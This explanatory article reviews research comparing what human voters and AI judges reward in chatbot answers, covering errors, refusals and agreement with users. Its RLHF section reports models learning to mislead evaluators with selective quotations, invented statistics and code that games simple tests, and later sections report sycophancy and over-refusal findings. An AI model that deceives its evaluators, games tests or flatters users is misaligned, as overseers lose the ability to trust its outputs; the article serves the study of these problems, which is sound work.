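# Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences: a study of what human and AI judges reward

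## How did the study break a preference into measurable parts?

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines why people and large language models (LLMs) prefer one chatbot answer to another. The researchers took about 5,240 pairs of answers from a public voting site and compared the two answers in each pair on 29 properties, such as length, politeness and freedom from severe errors. From these comparisons, they estimated how much weight human voters and 32 LLMs give each property.

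### Preference pairs in training and testing

A preference pair is two answers to the same query, with a label for the one that a judge prefers. The judge can be a person or a language model. Developers use such pairs to train chatbots, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by its replacement of hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. People label many pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes in a query and an answer and returns a single number. The usual objective, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write out, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

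P(A preferred) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores until the answers people chose are the likely winners. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers that earn high scores.

One variant, training on AI feedback, uses labels from a language model instead of people. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. It raises the probability that the chatbot assigns to the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the chatbot. This comparison keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the copy.

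Preferences also determine how models are ranked. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a query, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Elo, a rating system from chess, and the Bradley-Terry model as the algorithms that turn these votes into a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model is the formula above, with one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By its own count, visitors have cast more than 82 million votes.

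Human votes are slow and expensive to gather, so many benchmarks use an AI judge, a language model that picks the better answer or grades each one. The early case for AI judges rested on a finding by LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena. Its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators over 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

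All of these methods start from a label that records only which of two responses the judge preferred. Suppose response A is longer, friendlier and correct, while response B is short and wrong. The label is the same whether the judge cared about the error or just liked the length. A reward model fitted to thousands of such labels may learn to reward either, and you can't tell which from its single score. Li and colleagues point out that training on signals like this is known to produce chatbots that pad their answers and chatbots that agree with whatever the user believes.

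### The sample and the judges

The data came from LMSYS's 2023 release of 33,000 Arena conversations from April to June of that year, with answers from 20 models and votes from more than 13,000 users. Li and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations and removed all ties and "both are bad" votes.

That filter removes the cases where voters saw little difference between the answers, but it probably keeps the more reliable half of the data. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when the data were densest. So voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose without a similar shift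 in how they chose between two answers.

Preferences differ a lot between a coding question and a chat about feelings, so the researchers balanced the sample by type of query. They used moderation and toxicity tags to pick out 400 pairs with unsafe queries, and a classifier to sort the rest into ten scenarios. They took 820 pairs from each of the two scenarios that dominate the raw data, Knowledge-aware (open questions, explanations, fact checks) and Others. They took 400 from each of the other eight: Exam Questions, Code, Creative Writing, Functional Writing, Communication, Advice, Daily Tasks and NLP Tasks (language-processing jobs such as translation and summarizing). The total is 5,240 pairs, though Stanford AIMS Lab's *Preference Dissection*, a database entry that reuses the released data to study the AI judges, lists 5,239.

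Each pair already had a human label. To get the machine labels, Li and colleagues gave every pair to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30 open models of 6 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt asked which response better addressed the query and ended with the words "The better response is Response". The next token should be "A" or "B", so the researchers read the log-probability the model assigned to each letter.

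Language models often favor whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of content. To cancel out this bias, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged each answer's log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives X −0.4 and Y −1.1 when X comes first, then X −0.9 and Y −0.5 when Y comes first. The first answer scores higher both times, but X wins because it averages −0.65 and Y averages −0.80. The study excludes Claude and Gemini because the method requires access to log-probabilities.

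### The 29 properties

The properties fall into three groups. The 21 basic ones mostly describe the answer itself, such as being harmless, clear, polite, funny, well formatted or lengthy, or the properties labeled "contain rich info" and "admit limits". Five query-specific properties apply only when the query calls for them. For example, an answer can "support stances" only if the user has expressed one. The other four are clarifying an unclear intent, showing empathy, satisfying explicit constraints and correcting the user's mistakes. The last three properties are having no severe errors, no moderate errors and no minor errors.

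GPT-4-Turbo did nearly all of the annotation and was also one of the judges under study. It saw both answers in one prompt so that it would apply the same standard to each, and it rated them from 0 to 3 on each basic property. The researchers left the query out of this prompt except for the properties "relevant" and "novel", because they found that including it disturbed the ratings. Length is a word count. Several definitions include an instruction to ignore accuracy, so an answer full of invented detail can still score 3 for rich information, and the inventions should be counted only as errors.

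For the query-specific group, GPT-4-Turbo first checked whether the query met the condition, then rated the answers in a second round. In the whole sample, 1,418 queries set explicit constraints, 459 had an unclear intent, 401 contained a mistake or bias, 388 showed a subjective stance and 121 expressed feelings. For errors, GPT-4-Turbo first judged whether it could check the answers reliably, and the researchers excluded the samples where it could not. For the rest, it used its own reference answer as an aid and listed factual errors, contradictions of the query, wrong arithmetic and faulty code, each with a severity.

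The study then converts the two answers' ratings on each property into a comparison value. The value is +1 if answer A has the higher rating, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the ratings are equal. For errors, the comparison favors the answer with fewer. The property "lengthy" counts only when the shorter answer has fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one, and "relevant" counts only when one answer has a rating of 0 and the other does not.

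One pair of answers that Li and colleagues print in full shows how this works. A user asked for a Saturday itinerary in Paris from noon to 10 pm, with lunch and dinner, preferably vegan, and no museums or other things that take too long. The user chose Answer A, a bare list of six stops, over Answer B, which is more than three times as long, includes a museum and has two stops at the same "vegan bakery".

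| Property | Answer A | Answer B | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe errors | 0 errors | 1 error | +1 |
| No moderate errors | 1 error | 4 errors | +1 |
| No minor errors | 0 errors | 1 error | +1 |
| Satisfy constraints (mean of five) | 3.0 | 2.2 | +1 |
| Support stances (mean of two) | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Clear | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Grammatically correct | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Non-repetitive | 3 | 2 | +1 |
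| Contain rich info | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Lengthy | 102 words | 346 words | −1 |
| Relevant | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The other 18 properties are ties or do not apply. "Relevant" is a tie despite the wide gap in ratings because neither answer scored 0. The size of a gap does not affect the result, so four moderate errors against one counts the same as two against one.

The example also shows some noise in the annotation. GPT-4-Turbo recorded a moderate error in A because its dinner restaurant is not known to be vegan, but then gave A full marks on the vegan constraint. B's museum visit counts against B three times, as a broken constraint, an opposed stance and a moderate error.

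### From comparisons to a degree of preference

Each pair is now a list φ of 29 numbers plus a label. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from the list:

P(A preferred) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the weight of property i. This formula replaces the unexplained gap between two scores in the reward-model formula with a sum over 29 properties, each with a readable weight. For the Paris pair, the predicted chance that A wins is σ(S), where S is the sum of the eight weights marked +1 minus the sum of the two marked −1.

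If answer A is better on one property and equal on everything else, the sum is just that property's weight, and the probability that A wins is σ(αᵢ). Li and colleagues call this probability the degree of preference. With an invented weight of 0.4 for "clear", σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the clearer answer would win about 60% of the time. A weight of 0 gives 50%, which is indifference, and −0.4 gives about 40%, a mild dislike. When the answers differ on several properties, σ applies to the combined weights. If the clearer answer is also worse on a property with weight 0.3, the sum is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and its chance of winning falls to about 52%.

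The regression is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a prior belief about the weights and revises it using the data. The prior is a Laplace distribution with scale 0.1, which peaks sharply at zero. This prior puts 95% probability on degrees of preference between about 43% and 57%. The researchers drew 6,000 samples from the revised distribution and took the mean. They repeated this ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and averaged the results. They did this separately for each judge in each scenario, so a typical fit estimates 29 weights from about 360 pairs.

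The prior is a sensible guard against wild estimates from small samples, but it also pulls the estimate toward 50% for any property that rarely differs between two answers. Across the dataset, "funny" has an average rating of 0.08 out of 3, and "harmless" has an average of 2.90. A degree of preference near 50% on a property like these may mean that the property doesn't affect the judge's choice, or that the data had too few pairs that differed on it to tell.

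The fitted weights correctly predict human voters' choices 78% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo's 87% of the time. Accuracy is lowest, at 63%, for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, which Li and colleagues suspect has no consistent preference. They do not state whether they computed these figures on pairs held out of the fit, so the figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Still, 78% is respectable for data that combines the choices of thousands of people with different tastes. Annotators in LMSYS's more controlled test agreed with each other only slightly more often than that, though on different questions.

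### How far to trust the ratings and weights

The whole study depends on GPT-4-Turbo's ratings, and four of the authors checked these on 50 random pairs of answers. They agreed with 93.1% of the basic ratings and with 85.1% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had listed (160 of 188). They judged the list of errors complete for 90 of the 100 answers. This check is easier to pass than a comparison with people who rate blind, because the authors saw each rating before saying whether they agreed with it. High agreement is also easier to reach on properties that are nearly always absent. The authors agreed with 98 of 100 ratings for "funny" but only 83 of 100 for "relevant".

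The overall figure for the query-specific group is 85.5%, but it comes from very few cases. The 50 pairs contained six answers to rate on supporting the user's stance, four on correcting mistakes and none on empathy. Any result about those properties therefore depends on ratings that went almost entirely unchecked.

Li and colleagues acknowledge some limits of the design. The regression assumes that each property affects preferences independently of the others, which is probably not how real preferences work. For example, extra length may help an accurate itinerary but hurt one full of mistakes, yet the model has only one weight for length in each scenario. Li and colleagues also chose the 29 properties in advance, and they suggest discovering properties automatically as the next step. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) has since done this for human preference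 data, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does it for AI judges.

The properties also overlap. Longer answers tend to contain more information, and an answer with a severe error often has moderate ones too. When two properties usually occur together, a regression has little evidence for separating their effects, so a low weight on one may only mean that its effect was attributed to the other. "All else equal" therefore describes the formula rather than the actual pairs, few of which differ on only one property. The Paris pair differs on ten.

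A weight shows that answers with a property tend to win, after adjusting for the other 28 properties, but the cause could be something not on the list. Answer B in the Paris example, as printed, breaks off in the middle of a sentence. That alone might have put the user off, and none of the 29 properties covers whether an answer is finished.

A more direct test is to rewrite an answer so that only one property changes and see whether the verdict changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models in *RATE*. To show how badly simple averages can mislead, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. Comparing average scores then made it look as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews because they started with a vowel. Rewriting can also distort the comparison, because the language model that rewrites the text also corrects typos. They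 therefore rewrote each review twice, first changing the property and then changing it back, and compared the two rewritten versions, which had both been cleaned up in the same way. This removed the false effect. On real reward models, the apparent preference for long answers shrank so much that they suggest it may be mainly an artifact of comparing simple averages.

That criticism applies less to Li and colleagues than to a plain comparison of averages. Their list includes grammar, so their regression could have adjusted for the typos, but not for anything they didn't think to list.

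Rewriting can also test human judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same two-step rewriting to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, because correlation "can conflate multiple features". They then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority judgment with the choices of reward models and AI judges.

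Plausible explanations often fail such a test, at least for reward models. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o proposed reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. The researchers then added each supposed reason to the losing answer and removed it from the winner. Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the proposals. An explainer trained for the task reached 48% at best.

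The weights can still be useful. Movva and colleagues note about their own correlational results that a model can learn a feature from people's choices even if the feature didn't cause those choices. For example, if voters pick longer answers only because those are more accurate, a chatbot trained on their votes may still learn to write long answers.

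## Do human voters tolerate errors that AI judges punish?

Human voters mark answers down for severe errors, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo marks them down much more. The table shows how strongly judges prefer the answer with fewer errors of each kind, averaged over 11 groups of queries (the ten scenarios plus the unsafe queries).

| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
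|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.86% | 76.19% | 65.27% |
| Moderate | 52.45% | 58.00% | 55.67% |
| Minor | 49.01% | 50.11% | 50.54% |

For severe errors, these figures amount to odds of about 1.7 to 1 with human voters and 3.2 to 1 with GPT-4-Turbo. For moderate errors, the odds fall to 1.1 to 1 and 1.4 to 1, and neither judge has any real preference on minor ones. Human voters came close to ignoring moderate errors, which is arguably more worrying than their tolerance of severe ones. The annotation prompt defined a severe error as one that makes the answer "totally wrong" and a moderate error as one that still affects its overall correctness.

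Human voters usually value the absence of severe errors, although they are described as "less sensitive to errors" in the paper's abstract. In the paper's rankings of the properties, "no severe errors" is among the voters' top three in 8 of the 11 groups and first in four. It is in GPT-4-Turbo's top three in all 11 and first in eight. It is missing from the voters' top three for Advice, Code and Functional Writing. For advice, their top three are rich information, length and good formatting. For code, they are novelty, rich information and length, which is odd because a voter could run the program to check for errors.

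Voters were 13.3 percentage points less strict about severe errors than GPT-4-Turbo, but only 2.4 points less strict than the strictest of the other 31 models (last column of the table). GPT-4-Turbo therefore differs from both the voters and the other models, and the data don't show that AI judges in general punish errors that people forgive.

### GPT-4-Turbo as annotator and judge

The judge that stands out for punishing errors is the same model that listed them. It had its reference answer only when listing errors, but it had the same knowledge and gaps in both roles.

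Suppose GPT-4-Turbo learned the wrong opening date for a bridge. As annotator, it lists an answer's correct date as an error, and as judge, it probably votes against that answer. The regression counts this vote as sensitivity to errors, while a voter who knows the right date appears to tolerate an error. If GPT-4-Turbo instead misses a real error in both roles, a voter who catches it gets no credit because the error isn't on the list. Both kinds of mistake make GPT-4-Turbo look more sensitive to errors than the voters.

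Li and colleagues checked the error lists for 100 answers and accepted every listed error for 75 of them, so the result is unlikely to come mostly from GPT-4-Turbo agreeing with its own mistakes.

The check can't show whether an ordinary voter could have spotted the same errors. People who ask a chatbot about tax law usually do so because they don't know the answer. The study excluded answers that GPT-4-Turbo couldn't check, which keeps bad annotations out of the data, but it didn't exclude answers that the voters couldn't check. The remaining sample therefore suits GPT-4-Turbo better than it suits the voters.

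The 62.86% figure therefore mixes voters who saw an error and didn't mind with voters who never saw it. Only the first group tolerates errors in the ordinary sense. The data also don't show why GPT-4-Turbo is so far ahead of the other models. It may have been the best at spotting errors, or it may have benefited from writing the error lists. Lists from an independent source would help distinguish these explanations.

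### Disagreement among voters

Disagreement and carelessness among the thousands of voters also make their pooled votes harder to predict, which pulls every weight in the regression toward zero. GPT-4-Turbo is a single judge and doesn't have this problem. The regression could therefore give voters a smaller weight for errors than GPT-4-Turbo, even if the typical voter cared about errors just as much.

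The human weights don't all appear to shrink by the same factor, as they should if that were the full explanation. Converted back from the averages in the table, the human weights are about 0.53 for severe errors and 0.10 for moderate ones, against 1.16 and 0.32 for GPT-4-Turbo. The human weight is 0.45 of GPT-4-Turbo's for severe errors but only 0.30 for moderate ones, so at first sight voters discount moderate errors in particular.

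The regression's prior may explain part of that difference. It shrinks every weight toward zero by roughly the same amount, so small weights lose a larger share of their value. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4-Turbo's weights are 1.30 and 0.46 before this shrinkage, and that disagreement halves the human weights to 0.65 and 0.23. If the prior then takes 0.13 off each weight, GPT-4-Turbo's become 1.17 and 0.33, and the human weights become 0.52 and 0.10. The ratios of human to GPT-4-Turbo weights are then 0.44 and 0.30, almost exactly what the study found. The real shrinkage depends on how much data lies behind each weight, so this example shows only that uniform noise plus the prior could produce the pattern.

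The order of the properties is a better test, because uniform shrinkage doesn't change it. Length is among the voters' top three properties in four groups (Advice, Code, Communication and Knowledge-aware), but it is not among GPT-4-Turbo's top three in any group. Noise can swap properties with similar estimates, but a difference this consistent probably reflects different priorities. Voters also rank severe errors lower than GPT-4-Turbo does in three groups, which supports the same conclusion. The size of the gap, 1.7 to 1 against 3.2 to 1, is less reliable evidence.

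### When raters can check the text

Other studies help show whether human voters don't notice errors or notice them but don't care. Movva and colleagues' study and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* can't show this, because both removed questions with objectively correct answers.

Summaries are a useful case because a rater can compare them with the original. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 split each summary into single facts and checked each fact against the post. Whenever a rater preferred one summary to another, each feature found only in the preferred summary counted as a win over each feature found only in the other. A Bradley-Terry model then estimated each feature's strength from these wins.

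Having many invented facts was the weakest feature, with a strength of 0.0067. Having none scored 0.0377, so under the model an answer with no invented facts beats one with many about 85% of the time. But having none ranked only seventh among the favored features, behind matching the post's purpose (0.0742), clarity, style, fluency, coverage of the post and staying on topic. A single invented fact was in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten. This resembles the Arena result, in which people reject answers that are badly wrong but let small errors pass. However, the method doesn't adjust one feature for the others as a regression does, and Hu and colleagues found that good language and accurate content tend to occur together.

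AI judges can come close to people when choosing between summaries. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2024) ranked features of Reddit summaries by their influence on human choices and on those of several models. When GPT-4o chose between two summaries, its ranking had a correlation of 0.822 with the human one, which means that about 91% of pairs of features were in the same order. They also asked GPT-4o to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, and treated the higher-scoring ones as its preference. The correlation for these was only 0.156, largely because GPT-4o wrote longer summaries when aiming for higher scores. The published version, *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2025), reports the same contrast for summarization, instruction-following and questions about documents.

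This can be consistent with Li and colleagues' result, because a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how strong each preference is. Two judges can rank the features in the same order even if one penalizes errors twice as heavily.

### When an answer sounds right

Most Arena answers come with no source text to check them against, and their tone may affect whether voters notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by using hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked the errors and were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

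| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers had factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported errors in assertive answers less than a third as often. The researchers' rates are imprecise because they come from 300 answers in five styles, or about 60 per style. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for either problem to explain.

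In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors and another to rate overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings far less than refusals did. Factual errors take more work to spot than refusals, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other much less about them. This suggests that much of the apparent tolerance in human votes comes from not noticing the errors. Li and colleagues' rankings hint at the same thing, since an authoritative tone is among the voters' top three properties for Exam Questions and Functional Writing. It is also in GPT-4-Turbo's top three for Exam Questions, so AI judges may respond to confidence too.

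### When people are the stricter judges

If people often fail to notice errors, they should be stricter when the errors are easy to see. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a single character in each of a set of Chinese image descriptions to introduce one error, either in a person's age or gender or in the type or color of their clothes. Twenty-five students and several models rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing them either with the image or with a correct description.

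Students treated a wrong color as a serious error, scoring it about 20 points below a wrong age when they could see the image. GPT-4o scored the two errors almost the same. Students and GPT-4o differed more when they had only the correct description for comparison, with a wrong color getting about 38 points from the students and 79 from GPT-4o. ByteDance's Doubao was the only model to rank the four errors in the same order as the students. The test used only eight images and very simple errors, but it shows that AI judges aren't always stricter than human judges.

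Expert raters can also be stricter than AI judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 169 pairs of answers to research questions. PhD-level annotators with access to the cited sources had compared the answers in each pair. In some answers, the citations in the text didn't match the list of references. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Four open models that judged the same pairs showed no comparable penalty.

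When Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists, scrambled titles and false publication years lowered the models' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. But every model penalized a wrong past year more than an impossible future one. Mismatching the links and titles lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points. The models couldn't open the sources, so they may have been reacting to how the references looked rather than to whether they were valid.

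Across these studies, a judge's strictness seems to depend mostly on which errors the judge can detect. The students could see the wrong color and the researchers could open the sources, but an anonymous Arena voter asking about an unfamiliar subject has neither advantage.

### What this means for RLHF

If raters penalize only the errors they notice, a chatbot trained on their choices can score higher by making fewer errors or by making them harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found in a controlled experiment that such training made errors harder to notice.

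They trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the kind of data that Li and colleagues analyzed. In a second version, they trained the reward model on human ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they trained another small model and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

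Evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers judged correct | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
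| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions don't explain its results. The evaluators didn't get lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF.

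Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes defended one option and ended up endorsing the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and the model backed them with selective quotations or invented statistics that evaluators found more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read, but they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Developers who check a few outputs by hand might therefore miss the problem.

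These were small models from 2023, and the evaluators had limited time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current chatbots. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes it fairly clear that the problem came from rewarding what raters approved of instead of what was true. Replacing human voters with an AI judge would therefore help only with errors that the judge can detect.

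## How do human and AI judges treat refusals, admitted limits and agreement with the user?

Of all the properties that Li and colleagues measured, admitting limits is the one human voters dislike most consistently. Voters may miss a factual error more easily than a statement that the model is unable to help. "Admit limits" is among their three least preferred properties in 9 of the 11 groups of queries, all except Exam Questions and Functional Writing. For GPT-4-Turbo, it is in the bottom three only for Creative Writing and Others.

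The property of admitting limits covers admissions of mistakes and of missing abilities, such as having no internet access. A voter who rejects a response with such an admission may be choosing a correct answer rather than a bluff. If a user asks about a recent film, and one model says it doesn't know the film while the other describes it correctly, a vote for the second answer counts against admitting limits, just as a vote for an invented plot would. The regression has a separate weight for severe errors, which should account for some of the difference between these cases, but probably not all of it.

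In the Arena votes that Movva and colleagues analyzed, answers that claimed the model could generate images did about 3 percentage points worse than answers that said it couldn't. The effect is small, so this is only weak evidence that voters don't reward bluffing.

### Does GPT-4-Turbo favor harmless answers?

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo puts more emphasis on harmlessness than people do, but their rankings give this claim little direct support. "Harmless" is not in GPT-4-Turbo's top three in any of the 11 groups, and it is in the bottom three in five of them (Advice, Daily Tasks, Exam Questions, Functional Writing and Knowledge-aware). It is also in the human voters' bottom three in five groups.

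Nearly all answers are harmless, so most pairs tie on harmlessness and its degree of preference stays near 50%. Most other properties on the list are mildly preferred, so harmlessness can easily rank at the bottom even if neither judge dislikes harmless answers.

The 400 pairs with unsafe queries are more informative, because one answer is more likely to be harmful there. In that group, "harmless" is among the three lowest-ranked properties for human voters but not for GPT-4-Turbo. The claim therefore rests on a difference from human voters, mostly in this group, and not on a strong preference by GPT-4-Turbo itself. Its top three properties for unsafe queries are having no severe errors, correcting mistakes and sounding authoritative. "Correct mistakes" includes challenging a user's bias, so some of its preference for safe answers may be counted under that property.

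### Ethical and technical refusals

A model may refuse because a request could cause harm (an ethical refusal) or because it lacks the information or ability (a technical refusal). *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) separated the two kinds of refusal in 49,938 single-turn Arena pairs, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers. The classifier also identified disclaimers, which state a reservation but still help. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B then judged the pairs that users had voted on.

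The table shows how each type of answer changes the win rate, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary answer. The figures are adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of the competing answer.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6 | −5 | −11 |
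| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |

Users punish ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges punish technical refusals more. GPT-4o and the users agree almost exactly on technical refusals, so they disagree about refusing on moral grounds rather than about unhelpful answers in general. Llama 3 70B is harsher than GPT-4o on every type of answer, and it differs from users by only 9 points on ethical refusals, compared with 20 for GPT-4o.

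Ties complicate the comparison, because users called 31% of ordinary answers a tie and GPT-4o only 9%. A judge that declares fewer ties records more wins for every kind of answer. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama 3 70B. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27% of the time, respectively. The gap between users and the AI judges remains for ethical refusals but nearly disappears for technical ones.

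Both AI judges usually preferred the other answer to an ethical refusal. Training on their verdicts would still discourage refusals on ordinary Arena queries, though less than training on user votes would.

### What Arena votes teach about unsafe requests

Movva and colleagues found the same penalty without specifying it in advance. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression that adjusted for length estimated each feature's effect on the vote.

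On Arena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found refusals of toxic requests alongside answers that often contained unsafe content. Avoiding sexual content also lowered the win rate, by 14 points, and this effect didn't change when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so some voters apparently wanted the content itself and weren't just annoyed at being turned down.

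Crowdworkers chose differently in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic collected. An answer's win rate fell by 14 points if it went along with a violent or illegal request, and by the same amount if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Developers who mix the two datasets, as many do, train their reward model on contradictory preferences about dangerous requests.

Movva and colleagues tested how the Arena votes affect a reward model. A model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. They then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas such as math and instruction following. That score is still poor, but the gain shows that a small, identifiable set of votes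 caused much of the damage.

The same correction changes Arena's ranking of chatbots. After relabeling, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's original rank therefore depended partly on how readily it answered requests that the researchers think it should have refused.

### Refusals and newer AI judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith applied much the same method to three models from late 2025 in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of answers from Arena and two other datasets. The researchers measured how much complying with a request, instead of refusing it, helped or hurt an answer in the models' judgments, then compared this effect with human choices.

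GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewarded complying with inappropriate or harmful requests about 6 points less than people did. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 4 points below people, while the other two judges were closer to people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the only judge to mark answers down for expressing a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI. Newer judges therefore still differ from people, but the size of the gap depends on which company made the judge and how harmful the request is.

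The difference between Pasch's 20-point gap and the 4 or 6 points found by Wedgwood and colleagues doesn't show that the gap has shrunk. Pasch compared outright refusals with ordinary answers on Arena alone, while Wedgwood and colleagues pooled three datasets and measured a feature that varies by degree and is only partly about refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed position bias, choosing the second answer 61% of the time even though the order was random. A judge that chooses partly by position will show weaker preferences on everything else. This could account for some of a 4-point gap, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 disliking something that the other judges and people liked.

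### Agreement with the user

When a query expresses the user's own view (388 pairs), support for that view is the property Li and colleagues' human voters prefer most. Li and colleagues call this preference sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. For the same pairs, GPT-4-Turbo's top three properties are avoiding severe errors, being clear and providing rich information. When a query contains a mistake or a bias (401 pairs), GPT-4-Turbo's top property is correcting it, which is not among the human voters' top three.

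That description overstates what they measured. In the Paris itinerary example, the two "stances" were the user's wishes to avoid museums and to eat vegan food, and respecting those wishes is good service. The property doesn't distinguish between a preference that the chatbot should respect and a false belief that it should correct. The ratings behind these two results are also among those that went almost unchecked.

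*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found signs of sycophancy in human preferences, using a very similar regression. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

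"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each false answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who judged similar pairs also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they were misled by persuasive arguments rather than flattery.

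Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement by having an AI grader assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
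|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
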